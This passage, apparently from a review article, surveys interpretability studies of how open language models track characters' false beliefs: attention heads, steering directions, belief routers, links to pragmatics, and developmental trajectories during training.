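The effects of the two groups are additive. When the belief's status and the answer both changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the two separate comparisons. Across all 1,920 heads, the correlation between this sum and the actual effect was 0.98, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for each comparison alone. In Gemma-2-27B, the correlation with the sum was 0.99.

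Mostly the same heads detected divergence in all three tasks, but they could carry a different signal in each. For 22 of these heads, the researchers therefore calculated the average difference in output between cases where a belief was outdated and cases where it was current. They can add this difference, as a direction, to a head's output to make the model treat an outdated belief as current, or the reverse. They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. A shift of one logit between two answers multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

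On belief stories, the direction taken from photographs shifted the answer by 23.2 logits more than a random direction of the same size. The direction taken from belief stories shifted it by 20.9 logits, and the one from Python by 15.6, which still multiplies the odds by about six million. The belief direction came second even though the researchers had calculated it from the same stories they tested it on, which should have given it an advantage.

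Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. The table gives each effect as a percentage of what the task's own direction achieved.

| Task | Direction from beliefs | From photographs | From Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python | 36% | 39% | 100% |

In the stories, the outdated answer is always mentioned first and the current answer second, so the heads might signal "first" or "second" instead of "outdated" or "current". The researchers used Python programs to separate these possibilities. The heads' outputs varied much more with whether the list was a copy than with the queried item's position. Patching the heads also shifted the answer even when the answer's position was the same in both programs. Position is therefore an unlikely explanation for the Python results, but the stories alone can't rule it out.

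Another experiment shows that the signal only partly determines the answer. The researchers identified a single direction in the model's overall activity, just before the main answer-fetching heads, that distinguishes false from true belief. When they subtracted it in false-belief stories, those heads read more from the current location than from the old one, but the model answered with the current location only 5% of the time. Adding the direction in true-belief stories produced the outdated answer 31% of the time. Information about the answer must also reach the output by other routes.

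### One mechanism for beliefs, photographs and paintings

Steele and colleagues found a similar division of labour in versions of Qwen, Mistral and OLMo 2 with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models read sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." One part of a model's internal activity represents a colour without marking whether it is believed or real. Another part, which the researchers call a router, selects which of the two colours the model gives as its answer. This part is found at the end of the question.

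To show that the router selects a colour but doesn't contain one, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) copied it into the text about Anna from a text about another object in a third colour. The model's answer switched between Anna's belief and reality every time, and never to the third colour. When they removed the router for beliefs from OLMo 2 7B, the model's accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to 0%. *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, their paper, reports the same arrangement for paintings, memories and hypothetical situations.

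These results count against two explanations of how models pass false-belief tasks. If a model had memorised Sally-Anne stories, the heads it uses for them should not also matter for Python lists, which have no characters or plot. A direction taken from photographs should not work so well on beliefs if the model had a module dedicated to reasoning about mental states. The computation looks content-general in Shea's sense, unlike the syllogism circuit that other heads could override.

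Still, Sahin and colleagues looked for what the tasks have in common, so they may have missed processing that only beliefs require. One candidate is inferring what a character knows from what she can see, a step that caused many of GPT-4's errors with transparent containers. Sahin and colleagues also accept that their stories are so regular that a very abstract template could solve them.

The pattern-completion view predicts that researchers won't find a record of Sally's belief that they can alter to change all the answers about her. The results only partly contradict this. The pattern of heads comes from three stories with different questions: where Alice would go, what colour Jennifer would say Alice's hair is, and where Sarah would look for her book. But the researchers did not alter one character's belief and then ask several different questions about her.

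### Comparison with the human brain

People may track beliefs differently from language models. Sahin and colleagues review imaging studies in which the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, responds much more to stories about false beliefs than to similar stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Its activity also reflects what a person believes the situation to be, whether or not the belief is true. Researchers usually conclude that part of the human brain is specialised for thinking about minds.

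In 2011, Alicia Callejas and colleagues questioned whether the contrast between beliefs and photographs tests theory of mind or working memory. The evidence from brains and models also differs in kind. Brain imaging shows where activity is higher, which is closer to reading information out than to changing it. A region could respond more strongly to beliefs than to photographs and still use the same mechanism for both. So the difference between people and models may be smaller than it looks.

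### Shared mechanisms for beliefs and implied meaning

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) applied the brain researchers' method to language models to test whether the same parts handle theory of mind and pragmatics (working out what a speaker implies beyond the literal words). Across 48 open models, scores on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than tests of general language ability did.

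In 20 of these models, the researchers looked for units (single numbers in a layer's output) that responded differently to social stories than to matched controls. For example, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They then set the most responsive units, up to 1% of the total, to zero. This lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than zeroing the same number of the least responsive units did.

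The difference was small, though. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, theory-of-mind scores fell by 0.25, only 0.06 more than after removing the control units. Pragmatics scores fell by 0.30, only 0.07 more than with the control units, so most of the damage was not specific to the selected units. The researchers also could not show that pragmatics suffered more than general language ability. Removing units chosen using stories about what speakers intend did not have the predicted specific effect, even though those units should have been especially relevant to pragmatics.

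Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared "social world models" suggestive, which seems right. Removing the units damaged theory of mind and entity tracking (following which objects are where) about equally. That fits Sahin and colleagues' finding that belief tracking relies on parts of the model that also have other uses.

### How belief tracking develops during training

If models track beliefs by building on a record of the situation, they should learn to report the facts of a story before a character's false beliefs about those facts. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested this in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, using saved copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia models from different points in training. They used the stories in which David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge.

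OLMo 2 13B learned to identify where the wine was at the start and end, and who moved it, earlier and better than it learned to predict what David would think. This is the expected order, although it may only show that models learn easier things first. Belief tracking required both a large enough model and enough training data. The Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance whatever their size, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model.

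Other answers were inconsistent in ways that a single coherent record of the story should not produce. After "Marta thinks the wine is in the", OLMo 2 13B favoured the garage, although Marta had moved the wine to the fridge herself. The tendency was stronger when David had a false belief, as if his belief had affected the model's answer about hers. GPT-3.5 made a similar error about the person who moved the cat. OLMo 2 13B also tended to name Marta as the person who had put the wine in the garage, although David had put it there.

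The word "thinks", which made models more likely to choose the original place in Trott and colleagues' study, may explain part of this. Late in training, the model's accuracy suddenly dropped on stories in which David had watched the move and the question used this word. A bias towards the original place may therefore also account for some of the model's success on false beliefs. Later training to follow instructions did not fix this problem, but it improved the model's answers about false beliefs when the question did not mention what David thinks.

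### Mid-sized models and simple stories

Outside researchers usually can't edit the internal activity of the leading commercial models, so all these studies used open ones. Only Llama-3.1-405B had more than 72 billion parameters, and larger or newer models may use other mechanisms.

The most detailed findings come from very simple stories. Prakash and colleagues stated who could observe whom and made every container opaque, while Sahin and colleagues used three story templates with one change in each. Neither study shows what happens inside a model when it must infer that a character can see something through a window.
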